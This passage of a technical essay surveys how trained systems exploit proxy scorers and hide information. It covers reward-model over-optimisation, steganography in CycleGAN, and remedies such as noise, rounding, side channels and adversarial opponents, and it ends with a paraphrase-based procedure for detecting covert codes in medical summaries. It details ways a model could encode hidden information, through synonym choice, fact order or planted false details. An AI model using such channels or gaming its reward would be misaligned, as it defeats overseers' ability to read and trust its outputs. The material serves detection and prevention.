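Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models with public weights. The rewards mostly followed roughly a bell curve, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward. Producing the best text from this search in 1% of outputs would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.03, so they did not find the large gain in reward for little KL divergence that the theorem describes.

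If errors are light-tailed and independent of an output's true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. The gold scores in the 2022 experiments fell instead, so at least one of these conditions probably failed there. Independence is the most likely to have failed, and Kwa and colleagues also doubt that it holds in practice. For example, a proxy that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer.

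An ensemble replaces one scorer with several. If each of $k$ scorers has an error variance of $s^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $r$, the variance of their average error is

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the variance of the error by 40%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the scorers share. For instance, scorers trained on the same labels may all overrate long answers. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models help reduce over-optimisation, so real scorers evidently differ enough for averaging to be useful.

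Elazar and Goldberg also tried ensembles of adversaries. In the test with sentiment and race, the attacker's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 57.4% with two adversaries but fell to 54.8% with five. With ten, the encoder never learned its main task. Larger adversaries and heavier weights on the adversarial term helped only in some settings.

Designers can also refresh the scorer during training by collecting new human judgements of the model's latest outputs. Suppose training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

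$$R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The peak is then $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high, so four stages would in theory allow four times the improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* presents the formula only as a calculation under simplifying assumptions, and states that it should break down when the stages become too short.

Collecting new data matters more than reinitialising a network's weights. Elazar and Goldberg reinitialised their adversary at regular intervals and saw no improvement, because each new adversary learned from the same tweets. Ha and Schmidhuber propose returning the controller to the actual game, recording what happens, and training the learned simulation on the new recordings. Their own tasks were simple enough that they didn't need to do this.

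A majority vote is recomputed at every step, but only from the model's own answers. Several remedies in the 2026 survey have the same limitation. Co-Rewarding, for example, looks for agreement across related questions and uses a slowly changing copy of the model as a teacher. This makes an accidental majority less likely to become self-reinforcing, but a misconception that affects every version of a question would survive. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead gives verified answers more weight when counting votes. *TRUER* corrects the rewards with a separate network that stays frozen while the model adapts to new problems. The same paper describes CARE, which selects the problems where a correct label would help most. CARE needs access to correct answers during training, which majority voting was meant to make unnecessary.

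## Which training designs prevent these shortcuts, and what do they cost?

Variance terms can keep a representation from collapsing, and KL penalties or early stopping can limit how far a model exploits its scorer. These methods do little to stop a component from hiding information in its output, as CycleGAN's translators did. To prevent that, designers have tried perturbing the intermediate output, giving the extra information a separate channel, relaxing the requirement for perfect reconstruction, and changing the network that receives the output.

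### What noise does to a faint signal

In the composition with two weights, where $z = ax$ and the output is $bz$, a faint $z$ cost nothing as long as $ab = 1$. Now let $x$ have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that engineers add random noise with standard deviation $s$ to $z$ before it reaches $g$. The average loss becomes

$$L = (ab - 1)^2 + b^2 s^2$$

A large $b$ now amplifies the noise as well as the signal. For a given $a$, the best choice is $b = a/(a^2 + s^2)$, which leaves a loss of

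$$L = \frac{s^2}{a^2 + s^2}$$

With $s = 0.05$, the faint copy at $a = 0.01$ has a loss of 0.96, barely below the loss of 1 that $g$ would have if it always output zero. The readable copy at $a = 1$ has a loss of 0.0025. Noise therefore makes the loss lower for the intended solution, whereas without noise the loss is the same for both.

It is harder to remove information that the intended solution leaves out, such as the colour of a roof. There the honest map has $a = 0$, and a penalty $\lambda a^2$ again stands in for the discriminator. With noise and the best $b$, the loss is

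$$L = \frac{s^2}{a^2 + s^2} + \lambda a^2$$

This is lowest at $a^2 = s/\sqrt{\lambda} - s^2$, or at $a = 0$ if that expression is negative. The honest map has the lowest loss only if $s$ is at least $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. For $\lambda = 100$, a noise level of 0.1 is enough. For $\lambda = 1$ and $s = 0.05$, the best $a$ is about 0.22, so the hidden signal is more than four times as strong as the noise. Weak noise makes the signal stronger instead of removing it, which can still help because a discriminator or a person can detect a stronger signal more easily.

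Information theory shows how much can get past the noise. If a signal has power $P$ (its average square) and bell-curve noise has power $N$, each value can convey at most

$$\frac{1}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right) \text{ bits}$$

Even when the noise is as strong as the hidden signal, each value can still carry half a bit. That adds up to about 12 kilobytes in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 39 kilobytes for shifts of one brightness level without noise. A signal with a tenth of the noise's amplitude could still carry about 1,400 bits, enough to encode a few dots on a roof.

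To reach these limits, the networks would have to spread each bit over many pixels so that the noise averages out. CycleGAN's ordinary code wasn't robust in this way, but training included no noise, so a more robust code would not have lowered the loss.

### Noise, rounding and filters in practice

Bashkirova and colleagues added noise to the translated image on every round trip during training. The noise had a standard deviation of about 8 brightness levels out of 256 for maps and game frames, and about 13 for the two computer-generated actors. They chose the least noise that made the reconstructions lose details that a correct translation would drop, such as the texture of a road. Choosing the noise level this way requires no matched pairs, but someone has to know which details should disappear.

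Their palette test, which strips faint variation from the translated image, showed that noise reduced the hidden information but did not eliminate it. With noise, the test raised reconstruction error by 9.2 points instead of 27.4 on game frames, and by 12.3 instead of 21.8 on maps. The weights of the cycle terms stayed the same for maps, but the researchers also cut them from 10 to 5 and 3 for game frames, so the noise may not account for the whole improvement there.

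Rounding also limits how much information an intermediate output can carry. *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection* (Löhdefink and Fingscheidt, 2022) uses a CycleGAN whose segmentation network labels every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, sign and so on. Unlike the original CycleGAN, this one also trained on the correct labels. The segmentation network gives each pixel 20 scores, one per class, and a second network reconstructs the photograph from them. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt rounded each score to one of a few levels before the reconstruction.

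In the table below, accuracy is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. Reconstruction quality is in decibels, where higher is better. The last column is the bits per score multiplied by 20.

| Rounding | Accuracy of labels | Reconstruction quality | Room per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 25.4 | |
| 4 bits per score | 43.3% | 25.5 | 80 bits |
| 3 bits per score | 42.9% | 24.5 | 60 bits |
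| 2 bits per score | 45.1% | 25.3 | 40 bits |
| 1 bit per score | 7.7% | 24.4 | 20 bits |

The same segmentation network without a cycle reached 40.2%, so the cycle term improved the labels only when the researchers disturbed the scores. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt conclude that the two-bit version avoided hidden information. This is less certain because a pixel of the photograph takes 24 bits and the choice among 20 classes takes only 4.3, so even the two-bit scores had room for the whole photograph. Rounding may have removed the easiest ways to hide the photograph in the scores without making it impossible.

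When each score was limited to one bit, the labels became useless but the reconstruction was almost as good as before. The networks must still have been passing a lot of information about the photograph, apparently in place of useful labels. Tightening a channel can therefore remove useful content before unwanted content.

With random noise, accuracy ranged from 38.7% to 42.1%, with no steady trend as the noise increased. Much of the gain from two-bit rounding came from classes such as buses and traffic signs, which the network without a cycle never detected at the low resolution used. A stronger network might gain less from rounding.

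The opposite approach is to clean the image with a denoiser. In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) placed one between the two translators to remove faint, fine patterns. They then trained a network to label street scenes using pictures translated from day to night, and it performed better than networks trained on pictures from an ordinary CycleGAN or two other translation systems.

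In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) compared several remedies on microscope images. Their CycleGAN turns drawings of ellipses into realistic pictures of cell nuclei, which are used to train a network that finds nuclei. In one severe case, the generated picture showed a single nucleus, yet the second translator restored nearly the whole drawing from it. Their own remedy splits the generated picture into waves of different frequencies, as JPEG compression does, and deletes the highest half of the frequencies. They filter only the copy used for the cycle term, so the discriminator still receives the full picture.

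The researchers tested each nucleus-finding network on real microscope images. The table gives F1 scores from three training runs, with the variation between runs. A detected nucleus counted as correct if it overlapped a real one by at least 50% or, under a stricter threshold, 75%.

| Treatment of the picture | F1 at 50% overlap | F1 at 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 |
| Frequency filter | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 |
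| Frozen denoiser | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 |
| Random noise | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 |

Noise was the least reliable treatment, probably because it made training unstable. The denoiser left some hidden nuclei in place and required running another network at every step. The filter took little computation, but it removed real detail such as bright spots inside the nuclei. Finding the nuclei's outlines didn't require that detail, but another task might. A filter also leaves the lower frequencies untouched, so the networks could hide a code there instead, although Utz and colleagues found no sign of one.

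None of the treatments made the generated picture match the original drawing, so the researchers paired each picture with the drawing restored from it and used those pairs as training data. Their filter made the restored drawing match the picture, but the picture could still lack nuclei from the original drawing.

### A permitted place for the missing details

Noise makes the hidden code harder to use, but the cycle term still rewards a perfect reconstruction. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map a fourth channel, besides red, green and blue, where $F$ could store information about roofs and trees. Training would then put less pressure on $G$ to amplify faint details in the visible map.

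*Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) tests a related system on photographs of shoes and drawings of their edges. When the system turns a photograph into a drawing, an additional encoder receives both pictures and outputs a short code for what the drawing omits, such as colour. A translator then restores the photograph from the drawing and the code. A separate discriminator pushes the distribution of codes towards a bell curve, so people can also colour a new drawing by picking a code at random from that curve.

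The researchers compared the augmented system with a CycleGAN whose translators received random numbers but had no encoder. This CycleGAN still restored each shoe's colour, which it had hidden in the drawing. With five sets of random numbers, it produced shoes in various colours from a real drawing, but the same shoe five times from a drawing it had made itself. The augmented system produced varied shoes from both kinds of drawing, and noise in the drawing affected its reconstructions less. Its loss makes it unnecessary to hide the colour in the drawing as well, but doesn't prevent it.

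A side channel can also have too much capacity. If the code could hold the entire photograph, $G$ could reconstruct the photograph from the code alone, and the cycle term would no longer require the map to match the place. The code needs only enough bits to distinguish photographs that share a street map. Any extra capacity could encode the street layout, and the map would then no longer have to show it correctly.

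StegoGAN, by Wu and colleagues, learns what to put in the side channel. It is meant for collections in which one kind of content has no counterpart, such as the place names on maps. An ordinary translator that turns photographs into maps learns to invent names, because the discriminator expects maps to have them. StegoGAN avoids this in three steps:

1. To turn a real map into a photograph, the translator first computes internal features. A small network gives each feature a mask value between 0 and 1. The translator sets aside the features with high values, which should represent the names, and makes the photograph from the rest.
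2. To restore the map, the other translator receives the photograph and the features set aside. The system adds faint noise to the photograph, which should destroy any hidden copy of the names.
3. To turn a real photograph into a map, this translator also receives the features set aside from an unrelated map. It can satisfy the discriminator by copying those names, so it has less reason to invent any. After training, users give it only the photograph, and it should produce a map without names.

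A penalty on high mask values limits how much the network can send through the side channel. Without it, in a test on Google maps, the share of correctly coloured pixels fell from 41.7% to 26.7%, and the generated maps looked far less like real ones. The researchers explain that the network could then send everything through the side channel.

With the penalty in place, StegoGAN's error on 900 French aerial photographs was 22.5, compared with 27.0 for CycleGAN, using maps without names as the correct answers. In StegoGAN's maps, 66.1% of pixels were within 2 brightness levels of the correct value in every colour channel, compared with 15.1% in CycleGAN's. With a tolerance of 5 levels, the figures were 74.8% and 57.6%. More than 40% of CycleGAN's pixels were therefore off by between 2 and 5 levels. A faint hidden signal would cause errors of this size, but so would a slight overall shift in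 colour.

StegoGAN needs careful tuning. A heavier penalty on the mask makes the pictures look better but leads to more invented content, while a lighter one lets the mask set aside details that belong in the translation. Wu and colleagues concede that deciding which content has no counterpart is partly subjective. Computing the mask deeper in the network made it follow the printed names more closely, but strict accuracy fell from 66.1% to 53.5%. The added noise also protects only the generated photographs, and nothing similar disturbs the generated maps, where Chu and colleagues found the roof patterns.

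### Asking for less than a perfect reconstruction

Designers can also drop the part of the loss that a translation can satisfy only by taking a shortcut. A photograph shows the streets needed to draw a map, but a map lacks the detail needed to reconstruct the original photograph. A one-way cycle therefore keeps the loss for translating a map to a photograph and back, and drops the loss for the cycle that starts with a photograph. However, $F$ then learns to recover maps only from photographs that $G$ made. It may treat real photographs differently, just as the shoe system treated real drawings differently from its own.

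Bashkirova and colleagues recommend a milder version, which puts a smaller weight on reconstructing the more detailed collection. With a weight of 1 instead of 10, hiding information would have to reduce the average pixel error by 0.75 instead of 0.075 to offset the penalty for being detected by the discriminator. Hiding roof colours probably wouldn't reduce the error that much. But if the discriminator doesn't detect the hidden signal at all, hiding it lowers the loss at any positive weight.

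Other systems don't translate the map back into a photograph. GcGAN requires that translating a rotated photograph gives the same result as rotating the translated one. CUT uses a contrastive loss on small patches. For each patch of the map, a network has to pick out the matching patch of the photograph from a set that also includes patches from other places in the photograph. Identifying the right one among 256 candidates takes only eight bits, so the map can leave out most of the detail.

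In Wu and colleagues' tests on the French maps, GcGAN got 54.5% of pixels right by the strict standard and CUT got 46.7%, both far above CycleGAN. But both had higher average errors than CycleGAN (32.7 for GcGAN and 30.5 for CUT), and both drew place names and other features that didn't exist.

The invented content matters most in medicine. In another test, the systems translated one type of brain scan into another. All the source scans were from healthy brains, but 60% of the target scans contained tumours. An accurate translator would add no tumours, and a good discriminator could use their absence to distinguish the translated scans, as a collection, from the target scans. Matching the target collection requires adding tumours to 60% of the healthy brains. The adversarial term therefore favours the shortcut, with or without a cycle.

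When false positives were counted by whole tumour instead of by pixel, the rate was 23.0% for CUT, 22.4% for GcGAN, 22.7% for CycleGAN and 4.2% for StegoGAN. StegoGAN's rate is much better but still too high to trust a scan without checking. Dropping the cycle-consistency loss can remove a reason to hide information, but it doesn't stop the discriminator from rewarding invented content. In this case, the designers could also match the share of tumours in the two collections.

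### A partner that hasn't learned the code

A private code between $f$ and $g$ works only if $g$ learns to decode it, so designers can train $g$ on inputs that $f$ didn't choose. Examples include training the parts of a concept bottleneck model independently and training a predictor on randomly selected pixels.

Simply replacing $g$ during training is of limited use, because a new partner that learns from $f$'s outputs learns the code too, and $f$ can adapt to the weaknesses of a frozen one. Engineers can better avoid both problems by training the partner on independent data and replacing it from time to time, but they have to find that data and repeat the training.

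Bashkirova and colleagues evaluated CycleGAN with an independent network, which they trained on matched pairs to label game frames. They applied it to frames that CycleGAN had generated from label maps, and compared its labels with those it gave the corresponding real frames. The overlap was 0.203 for ordinary CycleGAN and 0.230 for the version trained with noise. Matched pairs could also have been used to train a supervised translator directly, but a small set can be enough for a check.

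They also tried adding another discriminator, the *guess discriminator*, which receives an original photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick out the reconstruction. Since both show the same place, its task is easier than that of the ordinary discriminator. On maps, error on the palette test rose by 7.5 instead of 21.8, a larger improvement than with noise. On game frames it rose by 11.4 instead of 27.4, but the system still hid some road markings.

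It isn't clear that the opponent itself caused this. The opponent never receives the intermediate map, and it rewards accurate reconstructions, which could even encourage hidden information. The researchers had also cut the weights of the cycle terms from 10 to between 1 and 2. They report that lowering the weights without the opponent gave unreliable translations, but not how much hidden information those translations contained.

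### An opponent that exploits the code

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) train an opponent to mislead the receiver by using the code. The receiver is a network called Arthur, which classifies inputs. A second network, Merlin, selects part of an input to help Arthur classify it correctly. The opponent, Morgana, selects part of the same input to make Arthur choose the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of them made the selection, and can answer "don't know".

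Morgana defeats the punctuation code, in which a full stop signals a positive review and a comma a negative one. Every review contains both marks, so Morgana can mislead Arthur by selecting the comma from any positive review. If the designers give weight $\gamma$ to errors caused by Morgana and $1 - \gamma$ to failures with Merlin, accepting punctuation adds $\gamma$ to Arthur's loss per review, while always answering "don't know" adds $1 - \gamma$. When $\gamma$ is above 0.5, refusing gives a lower loss, so Merlin has to select words that Morgana can't find in reviews of the other class.

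The researchers proved how informative the selections must be. They measure this by *precision*. If Merlin selects a feature from one input, precision is the probability that another input containing that feature belongs to the same class, averaged over inputs. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the rate at which Arthur fails to give the right class with Merlin's selections, and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana gets him to give the wrong one, each measured in the worse class. Then

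$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\, \epsilon_s / \alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\, \epsilon_s / (\alpha B)}$$

Here $B$ is the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's, and $\alpha$ measures how successful Morgana is compared with Merlin at finding the features that convince Arthur. Engineers can measure both error rates on test data, and none of the networks has to be optimal.

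The number $\kappa$ describes an awkward property of some datasets. For example, suppose one class contains six pictures, each of a different fruit, and one picture of six different fish. The other class contains six pictures, each of one of those fish, and one picture of all six fruits. Every fruit and fish appears once in each class, so none of them individually indicates the class. Merlin can still use any fruit to signal the first class and any fish to signal the second. Morgana can exploit this only in the two crowded pictures out of 14. In this dataset, $\kappa$ is 6.

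With equal classes, $\alpha = 1$ and both error rates at 5%, the guaranteed precision is 0.90 for $\kappa = 1$ and 0.71 for $\kappa = 6$. For $\kappa = 50$ it is 0.23, which is useless as a guarantee because an uninformative feature already has a precision of about 0.5. Nobody can currently confirm that a real dataset has a small $\kappa$. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that, even if $\kappa$ is large, Merlin would have difficulty finding the features to exploit. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision never fell below the bound they calculated assuming $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ were harmless. The bound was close to the measured precision for large selections but loose for very small ones.

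They also tested deliberate concealment by training the networks on census records to accept only men, while penalising Merlin for selecting "sex" as the reason. Without Morgana's influence on Arthur, Merlin selected "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur discriminated successfully. When the researchers required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to selecting "sex". Under a heavier penalty, Merlin avoided "sex" again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so Arthur no longer discriminated.

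The researchers had removed "relationship" and "marital status" from the records because both are closely related to sex. If those fields had been included, Merlin could have conveyed a person's sex by selecting them, without using an arbitrary code. Training with an opponent prevents the selector from using such codes, but not from using correlations that exist in the data.

An auditor could apply this to a company's hiring system by supplying a separate Morgana. The guarantee then depends on that Morgana being about as capable as the company's Merlin. For a table with 14 columns, the auditor can try every selection of up to seven columns, but this is impossible for images. The theory also covers only two classes. This limit still applies to the guarantees behind *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which extends the design from raw inputs to concept encodings.

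### Removing whatever makes the task easy

A different opponent modifies the input instead of selecting from it. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, worked with networks that learn about images by solving an artificial task, such as working out how far someone has rotated a photograph. A watermark can reveal the rotation, so the network may learn to read watermarks instead of recognising objects. The researchers placed a small network, the *lens*, in front of the learner. The lens trains to minimise

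$$-L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \|x_i - \text{lens}(x_i)\|^2$$

It makes the task as hard as possible while changing the picture as little as possible. Without the penalty for changing the picture, it could erase the whole thing.

In one test, the researchers added a small arrow to each image that revealed its rotation, then froze the trained network and used its representations to recognise objects. Accuracy was 17.8% without the lens and 76.8% with it, compared with 81.8% for a network whose training images never had arrows. When the shortcut was instead a slight shift between the colour channels, the lens raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%. On ordinary photographs, the lens improved the representations in every case they tested.

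The method assumes that features that are easy to learn are also easy for an opponent to remove. Some of those features are useful. For example, the lens might remove a dog's eyes, which show which way up the picture is but also help identify the dog. Minderer and colleagues therefore combine representations of the original and modified pictures, which keeps the useful information but also brings back some of the shortcut.

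*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) describes the lens as a method for removing local shortcuts, such as logos, and as limited to learning without human labels. The colour shift affected the whole picture, so the lens isn't strictly limited to local shortcuts. For compositions, it matters more that a watermark is already in the data, whereas $f$ can produce a new code after an opponent removes the old one, so a lens between $f$ and $g$ would have to keep training along with them. Bashkirova and colleagues considered training a network to model the hidden attack but judged that it would take too much time and memory.

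### A procedure, applied to medical summaries

Suppose a hospital wants 100-word summaries of long patient records. A network $f$ writes each summary, and a network $g$ uses it to answer 200 yes-or-no questions about the record. The two networks are trained together and rewarded for correct answers. Doctors will read the summaries, so the designers want every answer to come from what the summary plainly states.

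Designers should first check whether the intended solution can reach the minimum of the loss. In this example it can't if the answers are hard to predict, because 200 independent, evenly balanced yes-or-no answers take 200 bits and an honest summary has room for perhaps 30 facts. Training therefore rewards summaries that hide extra information. Designers could ask only the questions that a good summary should answer, or give $g$ the routine test results in a separate table.

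The next step is to list solutions that are easier to learn than the intended one. If half of the summary's 100 words each have an equally good synonym, the choice of words can convey 50 bits. The order of 30 facts can convey about 108 bits. $f$ could also add false details that only $g$ can decode. $g$ could ignore the summary and always give the most common answer, which would leave $f$ untrained.

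The designers can then have another language model reword and reorder every summary, and measure how far $g$'s accuracy falls. Some loss is normal because rewording can damage ordinary text too, so they should run the same test on summaries that doctors wrote. A much larger fall for $f$'s summaries suggests that they contain a code. Including the reworded versions in training would make that code less useful, but would require an extra model call for every summary.

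Paraphrase tests of natural language autoencoders showed that false details survive rewording. The designers can find such details by freezing $f$ and retraining $g$ alone on summaries written by doctors. If the new $g$ answers far fewer questions correctly from $f$'s summaries than the old $g$ did, the old one was probably using something that doctors don't put in a summary.

Finally, they need evidence that was not used in the training loss. Doctors can check the statements in a sample of summaries against the records, and answer new questions from the summaries. The sample should include summaries of records from another hospital. This is the most expensive check, but the only one here that directly measures what the doctors need.

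The procedure would miss rare failures. If $f$ adds a misleading statement to one summary in 100, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If it does so in one summary in 10,000, the chance is 3%. The procedure could also miss omissions. A summary might leave out a drug allergy because no training question covered it, and a doctor who checks only the statements in the text wouldn't notice. If the record itself is wrong, a summary that repeats the mistake would pass all of these tests.
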